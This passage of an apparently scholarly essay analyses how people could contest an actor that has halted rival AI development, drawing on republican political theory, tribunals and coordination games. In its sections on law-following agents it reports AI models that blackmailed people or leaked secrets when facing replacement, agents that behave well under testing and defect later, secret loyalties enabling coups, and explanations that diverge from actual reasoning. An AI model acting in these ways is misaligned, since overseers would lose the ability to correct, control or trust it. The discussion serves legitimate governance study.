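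The petitioners might also ask their own government to leave the agreement. But Finke includes the right to withdraw mainly in case a state outside the agreement comes close to building frontier AI, and would not recommend that right if there were no such state. Once one actor has stopped all rival AI development, no such state exists. A government that agreed with the petitioners would therefore have to make its case to the same forum as they did.

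## Why an actor that no one can compel might obey a ruling

Suppose a forum orders the halting actor to give the cancer researchers their permit, and the actor does nothing. No bailiff could make it comply, and neither could any army. The argument from permission starts from this possibility and has three premises:

1. A forum controls an actor only if the actor cannot ignore its rulings at will.
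2. A halting actor can overpower everyone else, so it can ignore any ruling at will.
3. A forum that an actor can ignore at will works only by that actor's permission, and permission that the actor can withdraw does not end domination.

If all of this is true, an actor that has halted rival AI development dominates everyone else however many appeal bodies it sets up, because those bodies have power only with its permission. This extends Pettit's case of the kind slave owner. Even if the owner let his slaves appeal to his brother and always followed the brother's decisions, he could stop following them tomorrow.

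### Courts without soldiers

No court can make its rulings literally impossible to ignore. In July 1974 the US Supreme Court ordered President Richard Nixon to hand over recordings of his conversations to a special prosecutor. The court had no troops to enforce the order, and Nixon commanded the armed forces, but he gave up the tapes and resigned about two weeks later. Nine months before the ruling, he had ordered his attorney general to dismiss a previous special prosecutor. The attorney general and his deputy both resigned rather than do it. A third official carried out the order, and the public anger that followed led Congress to consider impeachment. By 1974 Nixon had good reason to think that if he defied the court, he would lose the presidency and his own officials might not help him.

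An actor ignores a ruling "at will" if it can do so without facing consequences that other people control. On this reading, the claim about forums is right, and it matches Pettit's later view that outsiders must be able to make it hard for the powerful to decide any other way.

In a sense, most US federal courts exist by permission of Congress, which could abolish them by passing a law. But Congress would need majorities in both chambers after a public fight. That difficulty gives the courts some independence, which an appeals board lacks if a company's director can dissolve it by email.

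The argument therefore depends on whether a halting actor could refuse to comply without consequences. Its ability to overpower everyone does not guarantee that it could, because it might still need much of the world to keep working.

### The people a halting actor needs

An actor that has stopped all rival AI projects still needs staff, suppliers, money and governments that carry out its orders. If that actor were a treaty agency, its members would pay its budget, lend it inspectors and supply any soldiers it used. If a tribunal annulled a seizure order, a member could refuse to carry it out. European courts put similar pressure on the Security Council when they refused to enforce its sanctions listing of Kadi.

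A company would depend on its engineers, its lenders and a government that could cut off its electricity or arrest its directors. It would also need chips. The most advanced ones come mostly from Taiwan, and one Dutch company makes the machines that print their finest patterns.

A great power has its own army and tax revenue, but it needs its own people to obey it. In August 1991 a group of senior Soviet officials detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. They wanted the KGB's special forces to storm the Russian parliament, where a large crowd had gathered, but the officers decided against it, and the coup collapsed after three days. Amadori and colleagues point out that a state that won a race to superintelligence might not be able to stay stable internally.

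The actor's dependence on people who could refuse its orders helps a challenger only if those people take some notice of the forum. An officer who doubts an order but refuses it alone will probably face a court martial. A tribunal with no force of its own can make refusal safer by publicly ruling the order unlawful, because each officer then knows that the others have heard the ruling and can expect others to refuse too.

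A treaty could strengthen the effect by setting out the refusals in advance. It could end members' duty to help enforce a decision once the tribunal annuls it. National laws could forbid customs officers and soldiers to act on an annulled order. Members could pay the agency's budget in instalments, each due only after an auditor confirms that the agency has obeyed the latest rulings. The halting actor could still ignore a ruling, but it would then have to work without this support.

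Relying on the halting actor's need for cooperation gives people very unequal control. A Taiwanese chipmaker could punish the actor for almost any decision, while a village that wants a diagnostic tool has no such power. Soldiers who would refuse to fire on their compatriots may have no qualms about occupying a data centre abroad. Pettit's standard of equally shared control cannot be met if the outcome depends on whose cooperation the actor needs. A tribunal can partly correct this by hearing the village's case, but the village still depends on the chipmaker to respect the ruling.

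### When machines replace the people who might refuse

The strongest reply is that advanced AI will let the powerful do without the people they now rely on. Without AI, people staging a coup normally need many soldiers and officials to join in, or at least to stand aside (Filan 2025, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*). *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar 2025) describes three ways in which AI could change that, and argues that a very small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power, including in an established democracy.

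Leaders could replace human staff with AI systems that are loyal only to them. The head of an AI project could build systems with secret loyalties, such as military robots that pass every security test and later take part in a coup. Or a few officials could have sole access to AI that is far better than people at designing weapons, planning, persuasion and hacking, and use it to gather power until nobody could stop them. A halting actor would be well placed to use all three methods, since it would have stopped everyone who might build a competing system.

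O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, regard a varied and imperfectly loyal human workforce as an important safeguard against tyranny. They call an AI system that breaks the law whenever this serves its user an "AI henchman". Such a system would not fear prison or trade evidence for a lighter sentence, and its user might be able to erase its memory. *Treaty-Following AI*, a later paper from the Institute for Law & AI, cites experiments in which machines agreed to cheat on people's behalf much more often than human helpers did.

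*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) had already applied the point to the politics of the winning country. If a superintelligence would give a state a decisive advantage over foreign armies, it would give the few people who controlled it the same advantage over their fellow citizens. Democracy would then survive only through the goodwill and competence of those few. This extends the argument from permission to the halting actor's own citizens.

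A commenter on the discussion site LessWrong, responding to the coups report, pointed out that whoever seizes power this way has to trust the AI, because it would be hard to also use people to keep the AI in check. A ruler who replaced an unreliable army with AI might depend on a system that nobody understood. That should worry the ruler, but it does not help the cancer researchers, who would have no more influence over the AI than over the ruler.

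A halting actor could replace more people with AI if it continued its own AI development. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would be subject to the same limits as everyone else. They could automate a lot of office work, but they would probably still need soldiers, engineers and inspectors while the limits held. A company that used its own superintelligence to stop everyone else would need almost no one. In most imaginable halts, the halting actor probably could not ignore any ruling it chose to on the first day, but it could become able to within a few years. People who want enforceable rulings therefore have a strong reason to make sure the halt also binds the actor that imposes it.

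### Promises made before the halt

While other states can still resist it, a future halting actor might promise to obey a tribunal later. But the promise would have to hold after the change in power that makes people want it. In 1994 Russia, the United States and Britain gave Ukraine written assurances that they would respect its borders, and Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons the Soviet Union had left on its territory. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. *Treaty-Following AI* describes the same weakness in promises to share the benefits of AI. A leading state could break them once it was far enough ahead of everyone else.

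In Katzke and Futerman's account of states deciding whether to race, a commitment works if it changes a state's incentives so that keeping its word is always the better choice. A public statement is a weak commitment, since the only penalty for breaking it is a loss of credibility. It would be weaker still after a halt, because people who no longer trusted the halting actor would have no other AI developer to turn to.

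A better commitment would give others control of something the halting actor needs. Suppose the software that detects hidden data centres needs a new code each month, which any three of five governments can issue together. If the actor defied the tribunal, three governments could refuse, and the software would stop working because the other two could not issue a code alone. But the governments might also quarrel and leave the halt without its detectors, so it would be safer to attach the codes to something less vital, such as the actor's power to seize property. The actor would also have to be unable to write replacement software, which is hard to guarantee if it has the best AI in the world.

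All of this has to happen early. Katzke and Futerman expect that a state racing to superintelligence would work quickly, in secret and without consulting the public. Such a race leaves little opportunity to negotiate appeal rights.

### AI agents that refuse unlawful orders

If AI systems replace the officials who might have refused orders, developers could build the systems to refuse as well. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose that AI agents, which can carry out long computer tasks by themselves, should obey their users only within the law when they do sensitive government jobs. Such an agent would turn down an illegal order and would not use illegal means to carry out a legal one. Soldiers have a similar duty to disobey some unlawful orders, and employees have no legal duty to obey an instruction to commit a crime.

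They illustrate the difference with a story set in 2032. A US president who is losing an election secretly orders a team of military hacking agents to kill her opponent. Law-following agents would have refused, but these agents take control of his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge.

*Treaty-Following AI* applies the idea to states. A treaty-following agent does what its government asks unless this would breach a particular treaty. The paper sketches how the agent could reason before acting. In the case of the seized data centre, suppose a tribunal has ordered the raiding state to give the chips back, and one of its ministers tells the army's logistics agent to ship them home instead.

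1. The agent checks the instruction and finds that it might breach the treaty, because the chips belong to another member.
2. It finds the article on seized property and works out the plausible ways to read it.
3. If the text leaves room for doubt, it looks up the rulings of the treaty's tribunal and finds the order to return the chips.
4. It estimates whether the chance of a breach is within the level of legal risk that the treaty allows.
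5. It refuses, and perhaps suggests a lawful alternative, such as leaving the chips sealed for inspectors.

Going through all of this before every action would be slow and use a lot of resources. The paper suggests that agents might use a quick judgement to decide when a proper analysis is worthwhile, as people do when deciding whether to call a lawyer.

The case for building refusal into AI agents from the start is that punishing governments afterwards works badly. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) lists reasons including legal immunity, pardons and the government's far greater resources. Few participants doubted that the threat of liability would deter a government's AI agents less than it deters its human officials. An actor that had stopped all rival AI development would be even harder to sue.

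A state could enforce the requirement by testing agents before using them, by treating the official acts of untested agents as void, or by designing chips that run only certified agents. The last option would suit a halt, since inspectors would already be tracking the world's advanced chips. But the chips that matter here belong to the halting actor, so someone else would have to inspect them.

### Who tells the agents what the law is

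A law-following agent is only as independent as its source of law. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues consider several sources. The agent could use its own judgement, but it might reach a bizarre conclusion and act on it thousands of times. Alternatively, it could predict what a court would decide, which ties it to a human authority. Its prediction would have to ignore the possibility that it could bribe a judge or hide evidence. It would also have little basis for a prediction when a question is unlikely to reach a court, as many questions about a government's powers are.

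In the United States, the president can also issue interpretations of the law that bind the rest of the executive branch. The paper leaves open whether Congress could require agents that would sometimes reject those interpretations. For a halting actor, this question matters most, because if its own lawyers could tell its agents what the treaty meant, the agents would refuse nothing the actor seriously wanted. To constrain the actor, the agents would have to follow a tribunal whose members it could not choose or dismiss.

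Even then, the actor might change the law itself, as the Executive Council could in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. Agents that faithfully followed the amended agreement would carry out a raid that they would have refused before the change.

A tribunal that directs every agent at once would also have great power. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues worry that one judge could change how all law-following agents behave, so a mistaken ruling would do far more harm than it does today. They suggest that a panel of judges might hear such disputes. Under a halt, a wrong ruling could make every agent stop enforcing it at once, so agents should probably not act on a ruling that loosens the limits on AI until a second body has confirmed it.

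### Whether the agents would really refuse

AI's legal skill is probably the smaller problem. According to the workshop's proceedings, an AI model earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, and another earned several A+ grades in 2025. That year, judges at a leading international law competition for students gave anonymous AI-written submissions average to superior scores.

It is harder to know whether an agent will use that skill when nobody is checking. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, thinks the legal side of the proposal is workable but doubts that developers can make obedience last. An agent might appear law-abiding during testing and break the law once supervision weakens. *Treaty-Following AI* mentions tests in which several leading models, when faced with replacement, blackmailed people or leaked secrets, often against direct instructions.

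An agent's written reasoning may not reveal the problem either. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis asked AI models about customary international law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they believe the law requires it. The models described the proper method correctly and gave plausible answers. When the researchers pressed them, the models turned out to have skipped that method and drawn on general literature, including nonprofit reports. A tribunal that read only an agent's stated reasons could be reviewing an explanation that had little to do with the decision.

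Inspectors would also need to verify that the agents they tested are the ones the halting actor uses. The actor could pass the test with one set of agents and run another, or add a hidden instruction afterwards. Publishing the instructions would help only if outsiders could check that they were the ones in use.

Reliable agents would bring other difficulties. They would have a reason to look for legal ways around a rule, so they may find gaps that lawmakers never noticed. The workshop's participants also discussed how much people resent perfect enforcement, even of traffic laws they support. A human inspector may overlook a clinic whose computer is slightly above the limit, but a perfectly law-following agent would not. Some participants feared that treating agents as legal actors with duties of their own would draw attention away from the companies that built them. This would help a halting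 actor, whose officials could answer any complaint by saying that the agents had judged the order lawful.

### Control, or only predictability

If the technical problems are solved and the halting actor's agents never break the treaty, the people subject to that actor can predict much better what it will do. This is useful because a laboratory can plan around a fixed rule. But being able to predict the actor gives them no control over it.

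People would have control if their challenges could change what the agents do. If the researchers win their appeal and the agents then process the permit against the director's orders, the forum has controlled the outcome. If the agents follow only a fixed text that no ruling can affect, the researchers can predict a refusal but can't do anything about it.

The argument from permission also applies to the agents, because somebody can retrain or replace them. If the halting actor can do so whenever it likes, the agents obey the tribunal only with its permission. The people subject to that actor are then hardly better off than slaves whose owner chooses to listen to his brother. The agents make them better off only if changing the agents takes time, happens in public or needs the consent of others, for example because inspectors from several states control updates to them. But if nobody could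 update the agents, any mistake in them would be permanent. The tribunal, or whoever appoints it, would therefore need some power to correct them, and the halting actor must not hold that power alone.

Law-following agents could replace some of the safety that officials used to provide by disobeying orders. An agent's refusals would be easier to predict, because inspectors can test it thousands of times. An officer's refusal depends on personal conscience and personal risk, so nobody can tell in advance whether a given officer will refuse. However, every copy of an agent would have the same flaws, while a hundred thousand officers are unlikely to share one.

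### Rost's six conditions

The hardest case is one in which no outsider understands the system well enough to challenge it. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) asks what happens to theories of good government when the governor is far more capable than the governed. He imagines a superintelligent system with a limited role, such as checking that states obey a treaty. Human governments keep all their other powers, can suspend or dissolve the role, and must renew it periodically. He also assumes that the system at least tries to do its job. A treaty agency that used such a system to monitor a halt would come close to his example.

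Rost draws six conditions from political theory and AI safety research, and rejects any arrangement that fails even one of them. He admits that no existing institution meets all six perfectly. The last column of the table is an inference that extends his reasons to human officials who use superintelligent systems.

| Condition | What it asks | Rost's result for a superintelligent authority | Human officials using such systems |
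|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can people follow and accept its reasons? | Fails, and needs new theory | Fails where officials cannot justify a decision without the system |
| Accountability | Can a forum see what it does, demand an explanation and punish it? | Depends on technical progress | Officials can explain and be punished, if a forum can check what they say |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Depends on technical progress | Depends on whether anyone can remove the officials |
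| Non-domination | Can the governed contest and direct what it does? | Fails, and needs new theory | Fails if only the officials have the systems |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government cannot? | Fails, though better institutions might help | Fails in much the same way |
| Resilience | Does the rest of government still work if it breaks down? | Fails, though better institutions might help | Fails if everyone relies on one system |

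The two failures that need new theory both come from the gap in ability between people and a superintelligence. Public reasons have to be reasons that people can understand. Rost separates a system whose reasoning is hidden, which engineers might fix, from one whose reasoning people could not follow even if they saw all of it. He expects a superintelligence to be the second kind, since it would lose its advantage if it had to think only in ways that people can follow. Contestation fails because the usual republican remedy for domination is to reform the institution, and no reform would close the gap that causes the domination here. Rost concludes that Pettit's theory was never meant to define control in such a case.

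Rost also finds that checks which normally work separately would fail together. A central bank can be secretive and still have to answer to legislators, who can replace its governors. But no overseer could assess a superintelligence independently, so no one could see what it does, judge its explanations or contest its decisions.

A sceptic might say that Rost rigged the result by applying standards from democratic theory to something that by definition exceeds everyone's understanding. Rost replies that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions, with central banks doing fairly well on accountability. This only partly answers the objection. The standards can distinguish between human institutions, but any being defined as incomprehensible would still fail a test of being understood. Rost's second reply, that the failure reveals an unstated assumption in the theories,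 is better.

### What carries over to people who use such systems

The halting actors most people fear are human, which removes part of the problem. A director or a president thinks like the people who complain, can appear before a tribunal and can go to prison if somebody is willing to make the arrest. Rost's example of an opaque tool in human hands is COMPAS, software that predicts whether offenders will commit new crimes. Its maker kept its workings a trade secret, and in 2016 Wisconsin's highest court let judges use it in sentencing if they received warnings about its limits. A halting actor that refused to explain its software would mostly be hiding something people could understand, and a tribunal could insist on seeing it.

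The problem returns in full if an official can say that the system advised closing a laboratory, but not why. A forum could respond by upholding a decision only if a person can defend it with reasons the forum can test. This would sacrifice some of the system's insight, and the loss could be serious when the system warns about a training method. Less would be lost in decisions about permits, seizures and penalties, since most depend on facts that inspectors can check.

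The tendency of institutions to gain wider powers would remain almost unchanged. Rost describes three ways it happens. Legislatures give an institution more tasks because it has done well so far, a crisis pushes it beyond its mandate and everyone approves afterwards, or the limits of its role are vague. An agency that was good at finding hidden chips would soon get requests to look for drug laboratories and tax evaders. Formal objections may not stop this. In 2012, twelve national parliaments used a European Union procedure to object that a proposed law on strikes went beyond the EU's role. The European Commission withdrew the proposal, though nobody could have forced it to, but said it did so because member governments did not support the law. Rost takes the case to show that an advisory check works when politics already favours the objectors.

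Rost's worst result would hold for human officials if they alone had the advanced systems. A halt tends to create this situation because it forbids everyone else to build anything comparable, and the gap in ability between the halting actor and its challengers would last as long as the halt did. Rost thinks this gap leaves contestation without a clear meaning when the ruler is superintelligent. If the rulers are human, the tribunal could narrow the gap by using the same systems. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend sharing the most capable AI among several parties for a similar reason. A tribunal with its own copy could check the halting actor's claims about a dangerous training method, and could help a village prepare as strong a case as a chipmaker's lawyers could.

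The tribunal would have to get its copy of the AI system from the halting actor, the only supplier. If the actor had given its systems a secret loyalty, the copy would have it too. Engineers from several countries would need to inspect the copy before the tribunal relied on it and before the halt closed the laboratories where people learn to do such inspections.

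## Whether humanity as a whole can contest

The people in the third complaint, who think the reasons for the halt no longer apply, would probably claim to speak for humanity. A sceptic could reply that nobody can, because contesting a decision is an action, only agents act, and humanity is not an agent. On this view, a treaty that gave humanity a right to challenge the halt would have given that right to nobody, and the petitioners would only be several million people with the same opinion.

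### Three consistent voters and an inconsistent majority

*Can there be a global demos?* (List and Koenig-Archibugi, 2009) defines an agent as anything that has beliefs and preferences about the questions it faces and acts on them. Dogs are agents by this definition and so, with some stretching, are thermostats. A company or a court can be one too, if its members have a way of reaching judgements and acting on them. Humanity as a whole has no such procedure, and frequent referendums would not give it one.

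Pettit shows why with three voters and three linked propositions: p, "if p then q", and q. Let p be the claim that people can now control advanced AI, and q the claim that the halt should end.

| | People can now control advanced AI | If they can, the halt should end | The halt should end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter A | Yes | No | No |
| Voter B | No | Yes | No |
| Voter C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

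Each voter's views are consistent. Voter A, for example, thinks AI is controllable but wants governments to deal with mass unemployment before the halt ends. Yet a majority votes that AI is controllable, a majority votes that the halt should end if AI is controllable, and a majority votes that the halt should not end. The halting actor could cite the last vote, and its critics could cite the first two.

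List and Pettit proved that no voting procedure can avoid such contradictions for every possible set of opinions while treating all voters alike and all questions alike. An organised group can avoid them by treating some questions differently from others. If a committee let its votes on the first two questions settle the third, the halt would end, but if it let the direct vote on the third stand, the halt would continue. Whoever chose the procedure would decide the outcome. A committee can at least notice the contradiction and reconsider, whereas humanity has no meeting at which to do so.

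### Acting together without being one agent

The sceptic is therefore right that humanity is not an agent, but the claim that only agents act is doubtful. In *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017), the philosopher Thomas Simpson borrows an example of Pettit's in which holidaymakers on a beach link arms to pull a swimmer out of the sea. None of them could do it alone, and they have not formed an organisation with views of its own. Simpson calls such a group a team. He also imagines three officials who must turn their keys at the same instant to launch a nuclear missile. The three have the power to launch it together, though none has any power to launch it alone.

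Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, now allows for such groups. He calls a local council a plan-making group because it can work out what to do about almost any danger to the public. The lifesavers it hires are a plan-taking group. They have ready plans for a few emergencies, such as a swimmer with cramp or one carried out to sea by a current, and each does his or her part because everyone knows the plan and expects the others to follow it.

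Humanity could contest a halt by following a plan made in advance, if enough people knew what to do when the halting actor broke its rules and expected others to do it too. No such plan exists for the whole world, although a treaty could contain one. The plan would have to be simple, because billions of people cannot confer about cases it does not cover.

### What it would take to be a global people

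Some political theorists hope humanity could be more than a team. They ask whether it could become a demos, a people that governs itself. List and Koenig-Archibugi think earlier writers spent too long on whether a demos includes everyone a decision affects or only those who share an identity. They add a test, which a group passes if it could act as an agent in the way a state does, under some democratic form of organisation, even if it has no state yet. The population of a stable democracy passes easily, while that of a country in an intractable civil war does not.

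They break the test into two requirements. The first, external coherence, is that the group's collective preferences make sense. Suppose the world divides into three equal camps over climate change. One would most like all countries to cut emissions, then only rich countries, then none. Another ranks the options rich only, none, all. The third ranks them none, all, rich only. A majority then prefers "all" to "rich only", a majority prefers "rich only" to "none", and a majority prefers "none" to "all", so whichever option the world chose, most people would prefer one of the others.

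Such cycles would become more likely as the number of voters and options grew if every possible ranking were equally common. List and Koenig-Archibugi consider that assumption unrealistic, and even a slight departure from it can make cycles much rarer. Researchers have found few cycles in real opinions, though apparently nobody had looked at opinions across national borders.

The other requirement, internal cohesion, is that members have enough in common to accept and carry out a decision. If the second camp grew to just over half the world, the cycle would disappear, but people would be as divided as before. Cohesion mainly requires them to agree on what the question is about, so that they can place the options along the same line. They don't have to agree on the answer, except perhaps about a few fundamentals such as basic rights.

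People might see the options for the halt as lying along one line, from keeping it, through relaxing it in steps, to ending it at once. If everyone saw them this way, nobody would rank the middle option last, and majority votes could not form a cycle in which every option loses to another. But some people might think that relaxing the halt in steps would hand the technology to a few approved companies, and prefer that either everybody or nobody build advanced AI. If enough people thought this, a cycle could occur. Discussion across borders might help, since List and Fishkin have found in deliberative polls that discussion can bring people closer to seeing a question along one line.

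### "No global demos, no global democracy"

This slogan began as an explanation of the European Union's troubles, and sceptics later applied it to the world. In *No Global Demos, No Global Democracy?*, the political philosopher Laura Valentini finds four claims in it. She judges them by asking whether global democracy is an ideal worth pursuing, meaning that it would be good, has not been shown to be impossible, and could be reached without too much harm. The middle column gives her verdicts, and the last column applies them to a halt to rival AI development.

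| What the slogan may mean | Valentini's verdict | Under a halt |
|---|---|---|
| No decision applies to everyone, so global democracy is undesirable | False, since border controls restrict everyone's movement and climate policy affects everyone | Even clearer, because the halt would bind nearly everyone |
| People lack the trust and shared principles to make it work now | True, but no reason to abandon the ideal | The halt might come long before the trust |
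| Such a people could never form | Nobody has shown this | A halt lasting decades would allow time, if people could argue freely across borders |
| Getting there would do too much harm | Does not defeat the ideal | A struggle over who controls the halt could itself release dangerous AI |

She illustrates the present difficulty with the example of a democratic world body for climate policy. If it voted that polluters must pay, and this obliged the United States to take in millions of refugees from Bangladesh and the Maldives, the United States would almost certainly refuse. The halting actor would probably also refuse to comply with a worldwide vote to end the halt if it disagreed.

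Valentini replies that people could not have proved in advance that a society could do without slavery, and were still right to try. This is a good defence of a distant ideal, but it is less help to people already bound by a halt, who need a way to contest decisions now, before a global people exists.

### Challenging one by one, in everyone's name

Pettit's theory allows people to contest decisions individually. In his comparison with publishing, the people who use editorial control are "considered severally rather than collectively". A doctor in Nairobi might challenge a limit as too strict while an engineer in Osaka challenged it as too loose, without either having to agree with the other. Each needs only an argument that makes sense by itself. The forum has the duty to be consistent, and it is small enough to be a group agent. The sceptic's argument therefore proves less than it seemed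 to, because people can contest the halt without humanity doing so as a whole.

Why should anyone treat a stranger's challenge as made for them too? Pettit's recent answer is that someone contests "in the people's name" if the others, under their constitution, accept that he or she may claim that role. Judges or voters then decide whether the claim succeeds. A challenger therefore doesn't need a mandate from eight billion people, and two challengers may make opposite claims on everyone's behalf.

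The answer relies on a constitution that people accept, which a treaty agency might have and a company would not. It also still depends on humanity acting as a team in the background, because enough people must respect the right to challenge even when they dislike the challenger.

### Whose freedom is at stake

Pettit assumes that domination, even of a group, matters only because of what it does to individual people. On that assumption, a halt would give billions of people complaints, but humanity would not be a further victim. This would answer the sceptic, who might still object that if humanity is the victim of the halt, humanity should bring the complaint.

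Their complaint would go beyond being forbidden to build a superintelligence. In Pettit's account, domination is clearly objectionable when it threatens basic liberties, such as speaking, moving house and managing one's own affairs. Everybody must be able to enjoy a basic liberty at the same time, so building a superintelligence doesn't qualify if one person doing it could kill everyone else. But if the actor that halted development can search homes, silence researchers or seize equipment as it pleases, it threatens basic liberties, even if the ban itself is justified.

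Pettit names three powers that a state must not have over its citizens if it is not to dominate them:

- the power to keep them inside its borders against their will
- the power to treat like cases differently
- the power to choose whatever general laws it likes

Citizens can limit a government's power over them by protecting their right to emigrate, and through independent courts, the rule of law, elections and the ability to contest decisions. Under a worldwide halt, emigration would protect nobody, because the same rules would apply everywhere. The other protections would therefore have to be stronger than they are in a country people can leave.

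Unlike Pettit, the philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks people object most to subordination, which means ranking beneath another person. An agency is not a person, so it could not subordinate anybody, although its officials could. They would avoid doing so if, among other things, they used their power only for impersonal reasons, obeyed their own rules and answered to the public.

Pettit points out that officials could meet most of these conditions out of goodwill alone. In Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, the law gives Torvald power over his wife, Nora. If Torvald regretted that power and never used it, Nora might not be his subordinate, but she would still depend on his will until the law changed. Kolodny's conditions are a sensible code of conduct for a halting actor's staff, but people who cannot replace the staff have good reason to want somebody outside the organisation to enforce those conditions.

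### A ruler facing two groups

Ordinary people can enforce limits on a ruler only if enough of them act together. In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997), the political scientist Barry Weingast models this as a game between a ruler and two groups of citizens. The ruler may violate the rights of one group or both, and each group then decides whether to resist. Each group loses something by resisting, and resistance succeeds only if both take part. Weingast concludes that limits on a ruler last only if it is in the ruler's interest to respect them.

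In a version of the game with invented payoffs, each group has 8 when the ruler leaves it alone. A seizure takes 3 from a group, and a group that resists loses 1 whether or not the resistance works. The ruler starts with 2 and keeps whatever it seizes, but if both groups resist, it loses power and ends with 0.

| | Ruler seizes from both | Ruler seizes from B only |
|---|---|---|
| Neither resists | A 5, B 5, ruler 8 | A 8, B 5, ruler 5 |
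| Only A resists | A 4, B 5, ruler 8 | A 7, B 5, ruler 5 |
| Only B resists | A 5, B 4, ruler 8 | A 8, B 4, ruler 5 |
| Both resist | A 7, B 7, ruler 0 | A 7, B 7, ruler 0 |

When the ruler attacks both groups, each wants to resist if the other will and to submit if the other won't. Both outcomes are stable, so which one occurs depends on what each group expects of the other. When the ruler attacks only B, group A does better by staying out whatever B does, since it keeps 8 instead of 7. B knows this and submits. A ruler who understands the game will therefore attack one group at a time. A halting actor could do the same by closing the laboratories of countries with few allies.

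Group A has a reason to help group B if the game is repeated. Suppose that, unless A helps B, the ruler will attack one of the two groups each year, chosen at random. If A never helps, it loses 3 in half of the years, or 1.5 a year on average. If helping B once would end the attacks, A would lose 1 by helping and avoid an average loss of 1.5 in every later year. But A will take that risk only if it believes that B would do the same for A, and if both groups recognise the same act as an attack.

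This last condition is hard to meet. If the actor enforcing the halt raids a data centre in country B, people there may call it theft, while people in country A may suspect that B was cheating. Disagreements like this can make resistance fail even if neither side is selfish.

Weingast applies the model to England's revolution of 1688. The Stuart kings had been able to act against the Whigs with the support of the Tories. When James II turned on the Tories too, the two parties joined to remove him. They also drew up a declaration listing what a king must not do, so that both would recognize a future breach.

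### What a ruling adds

A forum can do for a single case what that declaration did in general. If a tribunal publicly finds that the raid was unlawful, people in A learn that B was not cheating, and people in B know that people in A have learnt this. Officials also learn from a ruling what to expect of one another. Dragu and Polborn (2013) argue that officials can learn this from widely known human rights laws too, so publicising those laws can make governments more likely to obey them. In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, Hadfield and Weingast (2014) likewise treat coordination as central to explaining how legal order arises.

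A ruling in the halting actor's favour coordinates people too. If the tribunal finds that B was training a forbidden system, other countries can stop worrying that they are next, and the halt becomes easier to enforce. A halting actor that expects to be right most of the time therefore benefits from an independent forum, but not from one that always agrees with it, because people would learn nothing from that forum's rulings.

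All of this assumes that the ruler needs at least one of the groups. Suppose the seizure succeeds even when both fight. Each group then ends with 4 if it fights and 5 if it doesn't, whatever the other does, so neither fights. This holds even if the tribunal announces that the raid was illegal and everyone knows that everyone knows it. As AI replaces the people whose cooperation a halting actor needs, the situation gets closer to this second case.

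The economist Roger Myerson described a similar limit from the ruler's side in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008). Someone trying to win power needs supporters who believe they will be rewarded. One way to convince them is to have a court or council where they would find out if the leader cheated any of them, and could all withdraw their support. But the paper finds that an established ruler who no longer needs broad support may ignore past supporters' claims. The governments, engineers and investors who helped impose a halt should expect the same if they had not secured such a council beforehand.

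### Could the people themselves become the master?

A people strong enough to restrain an actor that has halted all rival AI development might seem dangerous itself. Simpson argues that this danger makes Pettit's kind of freedom impossible. In Pettit's theory, a slave with a kind master is still unfree. Simpson imagines a slave with three masters. No master can interfere alone, but any two can together. If one is hostile and the other two are kind, the slave plainly depends on the kind ones. Simpson thinks the slave still depends on the masters if all three are kind, because two could change their minds together.

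Everyone lives among people who could combine against them. Simpson's example is a Dalit, a member of the group at the bottom of India's caste system, who draws water from a village well that higher castes also use. At first, an angry Brahmin looks for others to help attack him. Later, every villager has come to reject caste, and the Dalit no longer thinks about the danger. Only this change of heart protects him, and on Pettit's principle that is not enough.

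Simpson concludes that Pettit faces a dilemma, because the people can control a government only by acting jointly, in revolutions if necessary. If they have this joint power, some group of them can always crush any individual. If they don't, nobody controls the government, and it dominates everyone.

Pettit and the political theorist Frank Lovett reply that people are not able to interfere at will as a group merely because they might combine. Customers in a café full of hostile racists dominate a Black visitor if each knows that the others would back him up. Strangers with no such expectation do not, although they might come to. In Pettit's latest version of the reply, the people are a plan-taking team. Drivers jointly avoid collisions by following the rules of the road, but those rules contain no plan for attacking cyclists. Similarly, citizens have plans for voting, protesting and suing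 the government, but none for picking out one person to persecute.

Kolodny objects that the people could hurt someone just by ceasing to check the government, which would then do the harm. Pettit answers that a plan for checking the government is not a plan for ceasing to check it. He finds the same mistake in Étienne de La Boétie, a sixteenth-century French writer who thought that subjects could end a tyranny just by withdrawing their support, even though subjects who know how to pay their taxes together have no shared plan for refusing.

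Lovett and another political theorist, Sean Ingham, have also answered the objection by looking at collective action. They argue that whether a crowd has a power depends on what its members expect of one another, and people can firmly expect one another to resist officials without expecting one another to attack a neighbour.

These replies succeed against the claim that domination is inescapable, because no villager can change everyone's expectations alone. They are less reassuring about actual majorities, which have often had plans to dominate others, such as caste and racial segregation in the American South. Simpson's conclusion that freedom always depends partly on other people's civic virtue is probably right about such places.

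If a people can do only what it has plans for, as the replies hold, then humanity currently has very little power over a halting actor, because it has few plans. A treaty could supply narrow ones, such as a plan under which every member stops enforcing an order that the tribunal has annulled. Nobody could use that plan to persecute a small country. A worldwide referendum with power to change any rule would be more dangerous, since a majority could use it to ban one country's research or make one country pay for every inspection.

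### The General Assembly and a second, elected assembly

The UN General Assembly is the closest thing to a meeting of all humanity. Its 193 member states have one vote each, so Tuvalu, with about ten thousand people, counts for as much as India, with more than 1.4 billion. Delegates speak for governments, including some that imprison their critics. The Assembly's resolutions are mostly not binding, but no state has a veto, and the Assembly can ask the International Court of Justice for a legal opinion.

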